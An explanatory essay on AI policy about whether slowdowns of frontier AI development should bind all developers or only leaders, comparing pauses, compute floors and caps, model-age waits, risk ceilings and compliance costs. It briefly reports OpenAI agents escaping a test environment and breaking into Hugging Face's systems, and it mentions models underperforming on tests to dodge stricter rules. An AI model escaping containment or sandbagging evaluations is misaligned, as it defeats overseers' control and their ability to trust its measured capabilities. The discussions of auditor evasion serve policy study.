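# Uniform and Targeted Slowdowns in AI Development, and Why Leading Firms Sometimes Support Them

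## What a slowdown is and whom it would slow

A slowdown in AI development is a deliberate reduction in how fast AI systems' capabilities improve. For years, supporters of a slowdown were mainly academics, sceptics of the technology and local opponents of data centres. In the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies took up the idea, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he had discussed the need for it with the White House (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A government that wants to act on such requests has to decide whether to bind every developer or only the most advanced. Because the companies compete, this choice also affects which of them gets ahead.

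### How a frontier model comes about

The systems in question are large general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are the most capable yet built, or close to it. A new model goes through research, training, internal use and release, though these stages overlap.

Researchers test changes to a model's design, data and training methods in small experiments, looking for a recipe worth running at full scale. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Each error leads to small changes in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A pretraining run can occupy a large data centre for months. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming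 problems and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

After training a model, a company gives it to its own employees, who test it and use it for work, especially writing software. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). At release, the company usually sells access over the internet and keeps the weights private, as do the makers of all eight models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot withdraw them.

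A rule can act at any of these points. It can limit the computing power that goes into research, or the use of AI to automate that research. It can set conditions for starting a training run, such as requiring the company to protect its weights against theft first. It can require a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. It can also act at release. American officials intervened at that point in the summer of 2026, when they forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The later a rule acts, the less of the development it affects, because a company that may not sell a finished model can still use it to make the next one.

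### Slowdown, pause and release delay

Headlines tend to run these three together, and the difference matters for what a rule would achieve.

One example of a slowdown is Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment projects, and that customers kept access to every model already on sale. It is hard to say how much the delay slows progress, because researchers who keep refining the training recipe in the meantime may make up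 part of the six weeks once the run begins.

Outsiders cannot check the dates either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. A delay is therefore likely, but outsiders have only the company's word for its length.

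A pause is a temporary slowdown to zero. Altman said OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 after its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause applied only to OpenAI, since nothing obliged its rivals to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it down.

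In a release delay, a company withholds a finished model from customers while development continues. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Amodei, as relayed by Tech Trenches, the company probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months as a result. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing the frontier, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. They do, however, reduce sales and leave other developers with fewer new models to learn from.

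### Leaders, followers and the lines between them

A uniform rule sets the same requirements for every developer in a jurisdiction or class. A targeted rule binds only developers or models above a threshold, which legislators can set by training compute, revenue, spending or measured capability. The same requirement can take either form. A two-week wait before using a new model in research is uniform if it covers every company that trains models, and targeted if it covers only models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP.

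A rule can target particular developers through its wording, without a numerical threshold. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and dismisses it as far too small. The promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A law with that wording would apply to every developer on paper but restrict only whoever was ahead.

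The regulatory burden of a rule is the money, staff, time and sales a company loses because of it. Anthropic's voluntary steps illustrate the less obvious losses. They took six weeks of training time, put a hundred engineers on other work, and left Mythos without general customers for four months. For a company in a race, lost time may well be the largest loss because it reduces the company's lead, which is the number of months by which it reaches a given capability before another developer. Most comparisons measure leads by public release dates, which understates the lead of a company that keeps its best models in-house.

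As of December 2026, three companies are clearly at the frontier, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led at its most expensive setting on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests into one score, and that one step below that the leading models tied at 62.

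Whether a targeted rule would cover Meta and SpaceX, which now houses Elon Musk's AI company xAI, depends on where the rule sets its threshold. Both firms train their own large models and have signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. The other signatories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But TecAdmin counts only three big American laboratories.

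Followers are all the developers behind the frontier. They include smaller companies in the United States and Europe, such as Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and the French firm Mistral; open-weight developers; and Chinese laboratories such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi. These groups overlap, since DeepSeek, for example, is Chinese and publishes its weights. Alibaba has published many models but has not released the weights of its new Qwen4-Max. Unlike leaders, followers can make progress by learning from the leaders' models, methods and data, which is known as fast-following. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. A rule that slows the leaders therefore also changes what followers can learn from.

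### Why speed became a policy question

Earlier rules for AI dealt mostly with how a finished product might affect its users. The speed of development became a concern when AI systems began to do a substantial share of the work of building new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development if necessary. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program without supervision can help make its own successor. In the full version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing and training their successors, which then do the same job faster.

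A made-up example shows why this worries people who would be content with fast but steady progress. Suppose each generation of models has taken six months to build, and from now on each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The next four generations take 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 months, so all four arrive in under ten months instead of twenty-four. A two-month safety review fits easily into the first of these intervals but not into the third.

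Nobody knows whether real development will follow such a curve. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and the 80% is Anthropic's own figure. Computing power is also a constraint. As ChinaTalk notes, each step up in capability has so far required multiplicatively more of it, and a model that programs faster does not by itself produce more chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of his two essays on the subject, Amodei nevertheless gives a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026 as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown.

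One of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. Such a rule would also miss recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside the companies before any customer saw the model.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading developers published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. It argues that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, and that there is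 no way yet to slow everyone together. The letter therefore asks Washington to support international work on technical methods and institutions that could one day let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks for a means of slowing AI development, not for a slowdown itself. CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), described the signers as urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, and much of the public discussion took the letter the same way. The text does not support this reading, because it names no date, speed or event that should set off a slowdown. By contrast, an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called on all laboratories to stop training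 any system more powerful than GPT-4 immediately and for at least six months.

The letter's modest request helps explain why so many people signed it. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and 1,324 within days. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatures therefore show that many insiders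 want to be prepared, but not how many would vote to slow down now.

The signers were a small share of their companies' workforces. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), by thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. SpaceX was conspicuously missing. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than the rest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, thought the wording was too soft. He complained that readers could take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean either today's security lapses or human extinction.

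The companies themselves were also involved in the employees' letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Meta declined to comment for CNN's report, and Google did not respond in time.

The letter refers to "frontier-wide progress" without defining the frontier, so a signer could have had in mind three American companies or every laboratory in the world that trains large models. Slowing everyone would burden followers who may pose little of the danger, but slowing only the leaders would give those followers time to catch up. Two questions therefore remain: whether a slowdown should bind everyone or only the leaders, and what to infer from the leaders' request for one, when they know the technology best and also stand to gain or lose the most from how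 the rule is written.

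## Whether one rule can slow all leading developers equally

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is why the companies ask for a rule that binds all of them. The argument for such a rule assumes that a company considering a slowdown most fears losing its position relative to competitors, that a common rule leaves that position unchanged, and that a government can write and enforce the rule. If all of this is true, a leading company gives up little that it values, and everyone gains time to make the technology safer.

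The premise that developers care about their position relative to rivals is mostly right. Amodei writes that a company's good practices influence the rest of the industry more when that company leads, so even a developer with no interest in profit would have a reason to guard its lead. But a delay also hurts a company when its rivals are delayed equally. For example, a company that has borrowed to build data centres still has to pay interest on the loans.

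Whether a government can write such a rule is partly a legal question. A week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who forecast AI progress, published four possible rules. Its post, *How to pace the US frontier*, claims that Washington could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. A reader objected in a comment that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, and that agencies have only the powers a statute gives them. The reader is probably right that Congress would have to act to create a lasting rule, although officials delayed GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026.

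Enforcement is harder. According to Scientific American, Anthropic believes a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. How they could show this depends on the rule, so it is covered with each proposal below.

That leaves the premise that a common rule keeps everyone's position unchanged. Its truth depends on what "equal" means.

### Four meanings of "equal"

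A rule can treat companies equally in four senses. It can set the same requirements and thresholds for all of them. It can make each give up the same proportion of something, such as half of its research compute or a tenth of its profit. It can delay each by the same amount of time, so that each reaches a given capability, for example, three months later than it otherwise would have. Or it can leave the companies' ranking unchanged.

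Some of these imply others. If every company is delayed by three months, their order and the number of months between them stay the same. An equal share of cost is weaker, because it can preserve the order while the gaps grow or shrink. Applying the same rule to every company guarantees none of the other three. Legislators directly control only the text of the rule, because costs, delays and rankings also depend on how each company was using its resources when the rule was introduced.

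### Three invented companies

Suppose companies A, B and C own 1,000, 600 and 300 units of compute. A has many customers and uses 40% of its compute for research. B uses 60%, and C, which sells little, uses 80%. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models for customers. Research therefore gets 400 units at A, 360 at B and 240 at C.

Now suppose a government requires every company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers, which leaves A, B and C at most 300, 180 and 90 units for research. The rule cuts A's research compute by 25%, B's by 50% and C's by 62.5%. If the government instead caps research at 200 units per company, the cuts are 50%, 44% and 17%, so A loses the largest share and C the smallest. If it orders each company to halve its research compute, the cuts are equal and the ratios between the companies stay the same.

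ChinaTalk argues that because capability grows more slowly than compute, a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than that share suggests. The loss of pace can be illustrated by assuming that pace varies with the square root of research compute. This assumption ignores differences in talent and ideas. A different exponent would change the size of the losses, but the same company would lose most for any exponent above zero.

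On this assumption, the customer floor slows A by 13%, B by 29% and C by 39%. The cap slows A by 29%, B by 25% and C by 9%, and halving slows all three by 29%. Suppose also that all three start from the same point today, and that A would need 12 months to reach the next step in capability.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: research compute | 400 | 360 | 240 |
| No rule: months to the next step | 12.0 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
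| 70% customer floor: research compute | 300 | 180 | 90 |
| 70% customer floor: months | 13.9 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Cap of 200 units: research compute | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cap of 200 units: months | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Halving: research compute | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Halving: months | 17.0 | 17.9 | 21.9 |

Without a rule, A reaches the next step three and a half months before C. The floor increases that lead to more than eleven months, and the cap removes it. Halving, the most even-handed of the three rules, still increases the lead to almost five months, because a proportional slowdown adds more months for the company that already takes longer.

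Halving also affects the three developers' finances unequally. It frees 200 units at A, 180 at B and 120 at C. To earn money from these units, A must increase its sales by a third, B must increase them by three quarters, and C must triple them. If all three look for customers at the same time, prices will probably fall.

Halving is also difficult in practice because the government has to choose a date on which to measure each company's baseline research compute. Whatever date it picks, a company that expects the rule will move compute into research beforehand, and one that has just moved compute out of research, perhaps to work on safety, will be held to a lower allowance.

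### A full pause

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest rule and moving to better but harder ones as the government learns to run them. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for themselves. One way to write this pause is as a customer floor of 100%, under which any chip not serving customers must sit idle.

A pause comes fairly close to slowing all developers equally. Every company faces the same rule and in principle loses the same amount of time, because all research stops. A pause is also comparatively easy to check, since auditors do not have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research.

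A pause that applies equally to every developer can still cost some more than others. A company with many customers can keep selling its existing models, while one with few has idle chips and bills to pay. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, says it is convenient for Anthropic if competitors stop developing while its own billions in revenue keep coming in. The post is somewhat cynical by its own description, and a convenient proposal can still be a good one, but the point about revenue applies to any pause that allows sales to continue.

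How evenly a pause affects developers also depends on when it starts. A pause right after the three flagship releases of November 2026 would have left the leading developers nearly tied. A pause in January would stop Anthropic's next pretraining run at the start, and any rival that had just finished a run would have the stronger model to sell until the pause ended. The government could let companies finish runs already under way, but then they would hurry to start new ones before the deadline.

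How much such a company loses depends on whether its other research stops too. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. With research continuing, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. So a company about to start a training run would lose little under a rule that only postponed the run, but would lose the whole period under a full pause.

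Companies can also prepare for a pause by generating and storing training data in advance. During the pause, their researchers can keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, since this work depends more on people than on chips. When the pause ends, the company with the most accumulated data and ideas moves ahead. The longer the pause, the more the companies' ranking could change.

### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

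Under the AI Futures Project's next option, companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. In the invented example, A would have 50 units of compute for capabilities, B would have 30 and C would have 15, which amounts to cuts of between 87.5% and 94%.

Those cuts increase the ratio of A's research compute to C's from 1.7 to 3.3, even though they look nearly equal. Any percentage limit that binds all three gives them research compute in proportion to their total compute. Tightening the limit from 30% to 5% would therefore slow all three further but leave the ratio at 3.3.

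A percentage limit also lets a company restore its research by buying more compute. Under the simple 70% floor, A can get back to 400 units of research by enlarging its total compute by a third. To return to their own earlier levels, B has to double its total and C needs about 2.7 times as much. A limit in fixed units would prevent this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, among other options, holding research to zero or to 10% of compute spending as it stood at the end of 2026.

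A customer floor is hardest to apply to a laboratory with few customers. Suppose C cannot find more business and keeps using 60 units to serve its existing customers. If idle chips count towards the 70%, it can still use 90 units for research. If the floor applies only to chips in use, those 60 units must make up 70% of everything C runs, which leaves about 26 units for research, a cut of 89%. The wording of the definition of "compute" would therefore decide whether such a laboratory could carry on. C might technically comply by giving its services away, but only a rich company could afford to do that for long.

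Requiring companies to publish their safety research makes a safety research quota easier to enforce. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator who knows less than the company can hardly tell how much a project contributes to each. If the company must publish the results and most of the code, the regulator has less need to tell, because a company that passes off capability research as safety research pays for all of it and shares the benefit with every competitor.

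But publication may discourage researchers from testing safety methods on their company's best models and production code, for fear of leaking trade secrets, which would make the work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a quota of about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the quota to 25% only if the arrangement works. The company with the most valuable secrets loses the most from this part of the rule, and its competitors gain.

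To check the customer floor, the Project would place auditors inside the companies and give them about as much access as a privileged employee has. The auditors would have to watch for companies counting their own research as a customer's. For example, an outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to produce training data, and send the data back to the company. The companies would therefore have to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on what their customers type.

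A more recent version of the idea drops the customer floor and limits capability research directly. The web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would account for its chips. The company logs each job's hours, the person or program that started it, and the model and data involved, then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and a job that helps both safety and capability counts as capability work. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and an outside auditor verifies them.

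In one illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in the blog edition that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress once AI systems do the research, by about a year, though they are not very confident in any single detail. A direct cap is easier for a laboratory with few customers, which can put its spare compute into safety research instead of looking for buyers. But it also requires sorting research into kinds, which the earlier proposal avoided by using publication.

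Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They worry most about developers working on outside computers and mislabelling capability research, partly because a developer can do either without lying outright. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a cheating developer under a 15% cap could reach 21% and, under the square-root assumption, progress 18% faster than an honest rival. Under a 5% cap, it could reach 11% and progress 48% faster. The same error therefore gives a cheating developer a larger advantage when the cap is tighter.

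### Limits on the models used for research

Other rules restrict which AI systems may help with AI research, rather than limiting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago. Amodei proposes a waiting period, in wording that Lifland reproduces. For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, though the company could sell the model and use it for anything else. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

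Such a rule slows developers little while progress is steady and more as it accelerates. In the earlier example of generations that arrive faster and faster, one generation takes 1.8 months to build. With a 90-day wait, its builders would finish before they were allowed to use its predecessor, so they would get no help from it. With a 14-day wait, they could use the predecessor for most of the 1.8 months. People who doubt that AI will soon build its own successors can also accept the rule, because if they are right, it will slow development only slightly.

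Lifland generously assumes in his modelling that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates all come from one forecasting model with wide margins of error. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen its wait over time. Even a wait that applies equally to all developers may be inadequate. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that Amodei's proposals would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically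 (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

The same waiting period can slow companies by different amounts. Research continues during the wait with older models, so what a company loses depends on how much its newest model would have helped. Suppose one company's researchers work three times as fast with the new model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the old one. During a 90-day wait, they do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. If another company's new model multiplies its researchers' speed by 1.2 and its old one by 1.1, that company loses about a week.

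The company whose research relies most on its own models therefore slows down the most. Anthropic may be among the most affected. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though the amount of code is at best a rough measure of research. Supporters of the rule see this inequality as a merit, because they most want to slow the company closest to a self-improving system. IFP, a think tank, would target companies more narrowly. Under its proposal, the government would act only once a company's automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk, and would then push that company to move resources to customers or other uses.

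How the rule defines a new model matters at least as much. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and company B finishes an equally good one on 1 March. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than the company's own previous model, A may use its model for research from 1 April and B from 30 May, so A keeps its two-month lead. If it means greater than any model yet built, only A's model counts as an advance, and B may use its model from 1 March. B then has better research tools than A for a month, despite being in second place. Anthropic's promise uses the second definition, which is harmless in a voluntary experiment but would be odd in a law.

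The nine-month rule avoids this because it depends only on a model's age. It also removes the leader's advantage of better in-house tools if the leader has put its model on sale by the time the model is nine months old, since every developer can then do research with that same model. The leader still has its compute, staff and unpublished methods.

Both rules share some loopholes. A company can split an advance into small steps, none of them "significant". It can also declare training finished and then continue reinforcement learning during the waiting period. If any further training restarted the waiting period, routine corrections would keep a model out of use indefinitely. Companies would also present capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day promise exempts alignment, security and safety work, and that the company itself decides which work qualifies.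 The AI Futures Project would like similar exemptions but would give them up if companies abused them.

Someone therefore has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a government imposing a waiting period would still have to track chips, because a company could run the forbidden model on computers that the auditors do not know about. To confirm that the company is complying, the auditors need a full account of its compute, just as they would for a cap.

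In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that caps slow research immediately, while lags have their effect later. They rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if that were politically feasible. Combining them might also slow companies more equally, since a customer floor falls hardest on the company with few customers and a lag on the company with the most advanced tools, but the two burdens would be equal only by luck.

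### A ceiling on risk

For the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits the existential risk each company creates, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, rather than its pace of development. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a ceiling of, for example, 1% per month. The ceiling is the same for every company, and the government weights the assessors' estimates the same way each time.

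The 1% comes from an illustration with three frontier companies and a dangerous period that would last 18 months at full speed. At 1% a month each, the three companies would create a total risk of about 42%, which the Project defends only as better than the 75% it assumes for an unrestrained race. The ceiling also depends on the number of companies. With six, each would have to stay near 0.5% a month to keep the total the same, so every new company would lower the limit for the others.

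The rule delays the company with the most capable or least well-controlled models most, and it isn't meant to delay every company equally. A follower with weaker models is already under the ceiling and can continue at full speed until it catches up. A leader can respond by choosing a safer design or guarding its models better. The Project considers this the rule's main advantage, because the other options give a company no credit for being careful.

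The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes a related proposal from Jakub Pachocki for common limits that no developer would cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He has not said where the first limit should be. The leading developer would reach each limit first and wait there while the others caught up. Of all these proposals, this one would probably do the most to erase a lead, and it comes from a company at the frontier.

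A risk ceiling is the easiest rule to manipulate, because estimating existential risk is a matter of judgement. Companies will press the assessors to be lenient. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and has the same doubt about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Westover adds that safety arguments are complicated and have no agreed standard, so officials could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

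Any rule that depends on insiders is weaker when their access is limited. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not fully kept the promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The same rule is stricter for a company that opens its records than for one that restricts access to them.

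### Whether compute rules apply to everyone equally

The AI Futures Project argues that its compute-based options would apply to all frontier companies equally, and that a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. A company could still bribe officials to overlook forbidden research, but this corruption would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk.

Once the number is fixed, this is largely right. Auditors can be wrong about whether a company used 31% of its compute for research, but the share is a matter of fact, and the company can contest their finding with its own records. It would have no comparable protection against a risk estimate.

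A government can favor one company through its choice of number, even if the rule names no company and applies the same number to all. In the invented example, a government that wanted to help A could set the customer floor at 60%. A already meets that floor and would lose nothing, while B's research compute would fall by a third and C's by half. A government that preferred C could cap research at 240 units, which would not affect C but would cut A's research compute by 40% and B's by a third. With verified disclosures, officials would know each company's allocation before they picked the number.

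Officials would also keep some discretion after the rule takes effect. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the floors repeatedly as it learns. A company might have its models underperform on the tests to avoid a stricter floor, although the Project thinks auditors could detect this. Officials would also approve exceptions to the publication rule and decide how many hours on one company's chips equal an hour on another's. If they rate a Google chip 10% too high, a company that relies on it could do about 10% less research with the same allowance. These decisions are less open to abuse than a risk ceiling, but the design of a compute rule can still single out a company, even if its enforcement cannot.

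### How much equality the argument needs

| Rule | Same rule | Same share of cost | Same loss of time | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Yes | No, sales continue | Nearly, if short | Likely, if short |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | Yes | No | No | Shifts towards total compute |
| Nine-month-old models only | Yes | No | No | Likely, with smaller gaps |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, if each company's own last model is the yardstick | No | No, but the gap is at most the wait itself for each model | Likely, with the same yardstick |
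| Risk ceiling | In wording | No | No | No, followers catch up |

None of the proposals would burden all the companies equally. The argument would fail if it required an equal burden, but it may not require one. Congress can bind companies that object, and it does so in most industries. The premise that a slowdown would leave the companies' relative positions unchanged matters most where their support or honest cooperation is necessary. To offer either, each company has to expect to gain more from a slower and safer race than it would lose to its rivals.

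Duration matters a great deal. In three months under the 70% floor, A loses the equivalent of 0.4 months of progress at its former pace, and C loses 1.2. C can probably tolerate a difference of three weeks. After a year, the losses are 1.6 and 4.7 months, and the difference of three months is nearly as large as A's original lead over C. An unequal rule that expires after a quarter may therefore be fairer in effect than a better-balanced one that runs for years, if the government does not renew it.

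A developer a year ahead of the next can tolerate a rule that delays it a month longer than its rivals, but among the leaders of late 2026, a month could decide who is first. A rule that slows companies only roughly equally is therefore least likely to satisfy them when the race is closest, which is also when they have most reason to want a rule.

The developers also know their own figures, so A can work out that a customer floor would widen its lead, and C that a cap in fixed units would erase A's lead. Both can sincerely ask the government to slow everyone equally and still oppose each other's bill.

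## Compliance costs and company size

The three invented companies could all afford to train a large model, but most developers cannot, and a common objection on their behalf concerns the cost of compliance. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published the second of his essays, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The plan includes risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wrote that they do not work for the "long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses. He is largely right about audits and paperwork, but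 a waiting period imposes a different kind of burden.

### Fixed costs, running costs and delay

Most of the cost of an audit is fixed, meaning that it stays the same however much a company sells. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and a check of its safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. An auditor needs about as long to examine a model with ten thousand users as one with a hundred million. Hiring lawyers to work out what a new law requires also costs about the same regardless of the number of users. So do secure facilities, because a model's weights are equally easy to steal however many people use it. Some fixed costs return every year, while others, such as setting up a record-keeping system, come mainly at the start.

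Many duties apply to each model separately. Sacks adds that large laboratories absorb the costs especially well when they sell a single model family. If a risk assessment costs $200,000, a company that sells one model to millions of customers pays that sum once. A consultancy that trains fifty small models for fifty clients would pay $10 million, provided the law covered those models.

Running costs grow with output. A developer that has to screen customers' requests for attempts to build weapons pays for computing power on every request, and it needs more investigators as it gains users. These costs are a roughly similar share of revenue for large and small companies.

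When a new model is delayed, the company loses the sales it would have brought in but still pays wages, rent and interest. Amodei's waiting period allows sales of the new model, so the loss comes one generation later, when slower research delays the successor.

### The same rule for two companies

If a law costs every developer $1 million a year in audits and legal staff, a company with $50 billion in annual sales spends 0.002% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million in sales spends 2%.

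Now suppose the law also delays each company's next model by a month. The large company leads the field and its customers pay for the best model available, so a new model raises its sales by 24%. The small company sells a specialised product, and a new model raises its sales by 6%.

| | Leader, revenue of $50 billion | Small developer, revenue of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per year | $1 million (0.002%) | $1 million (2%) |
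| Sales lost in a month's delay | $1 billion (2%) | $250,000 (0.5%) |
| Total share of revenue, one month's delay | 2.002% | 2.5% |
| Total share of revenue, two months' delay | 4.002% | 3% |

The leader loses far more money than the small developer after a one-month delay. The leader's burden is also larger as a share of revenue once the delay exceeds about 40 days.

This reversal depends on the leader gaining more from a new model than the small company does. If a new model raised both companies' sales by 24%, each month of delay would cost both 2% of revenue, and the small company's total cost would always be a larger share of its revenue. The leader also loses less if its rivals have to wait too, because its customers then have no better model to switch to.

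A delay can also harm a start-up by more than the sales it loses. A company that earns $50 million a year and spends $110 million uses up $5 million of its investors' money every month. If those investors want to see a new model before they invest more, a long delay could bankrupt the company even if it loses few sales.

### Who bears the burden in other industries

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that compliance's share of spending does not steadily fall as companies grow, as it would if only fixed costs mattered. The paper scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation. It then combined the scores with a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance. The average is 1.34% on the narrowest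 definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax work.

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At about that size, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, which implies that it is about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest. Trebbi and Zhang report the same 47% and 18% figures in the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*.

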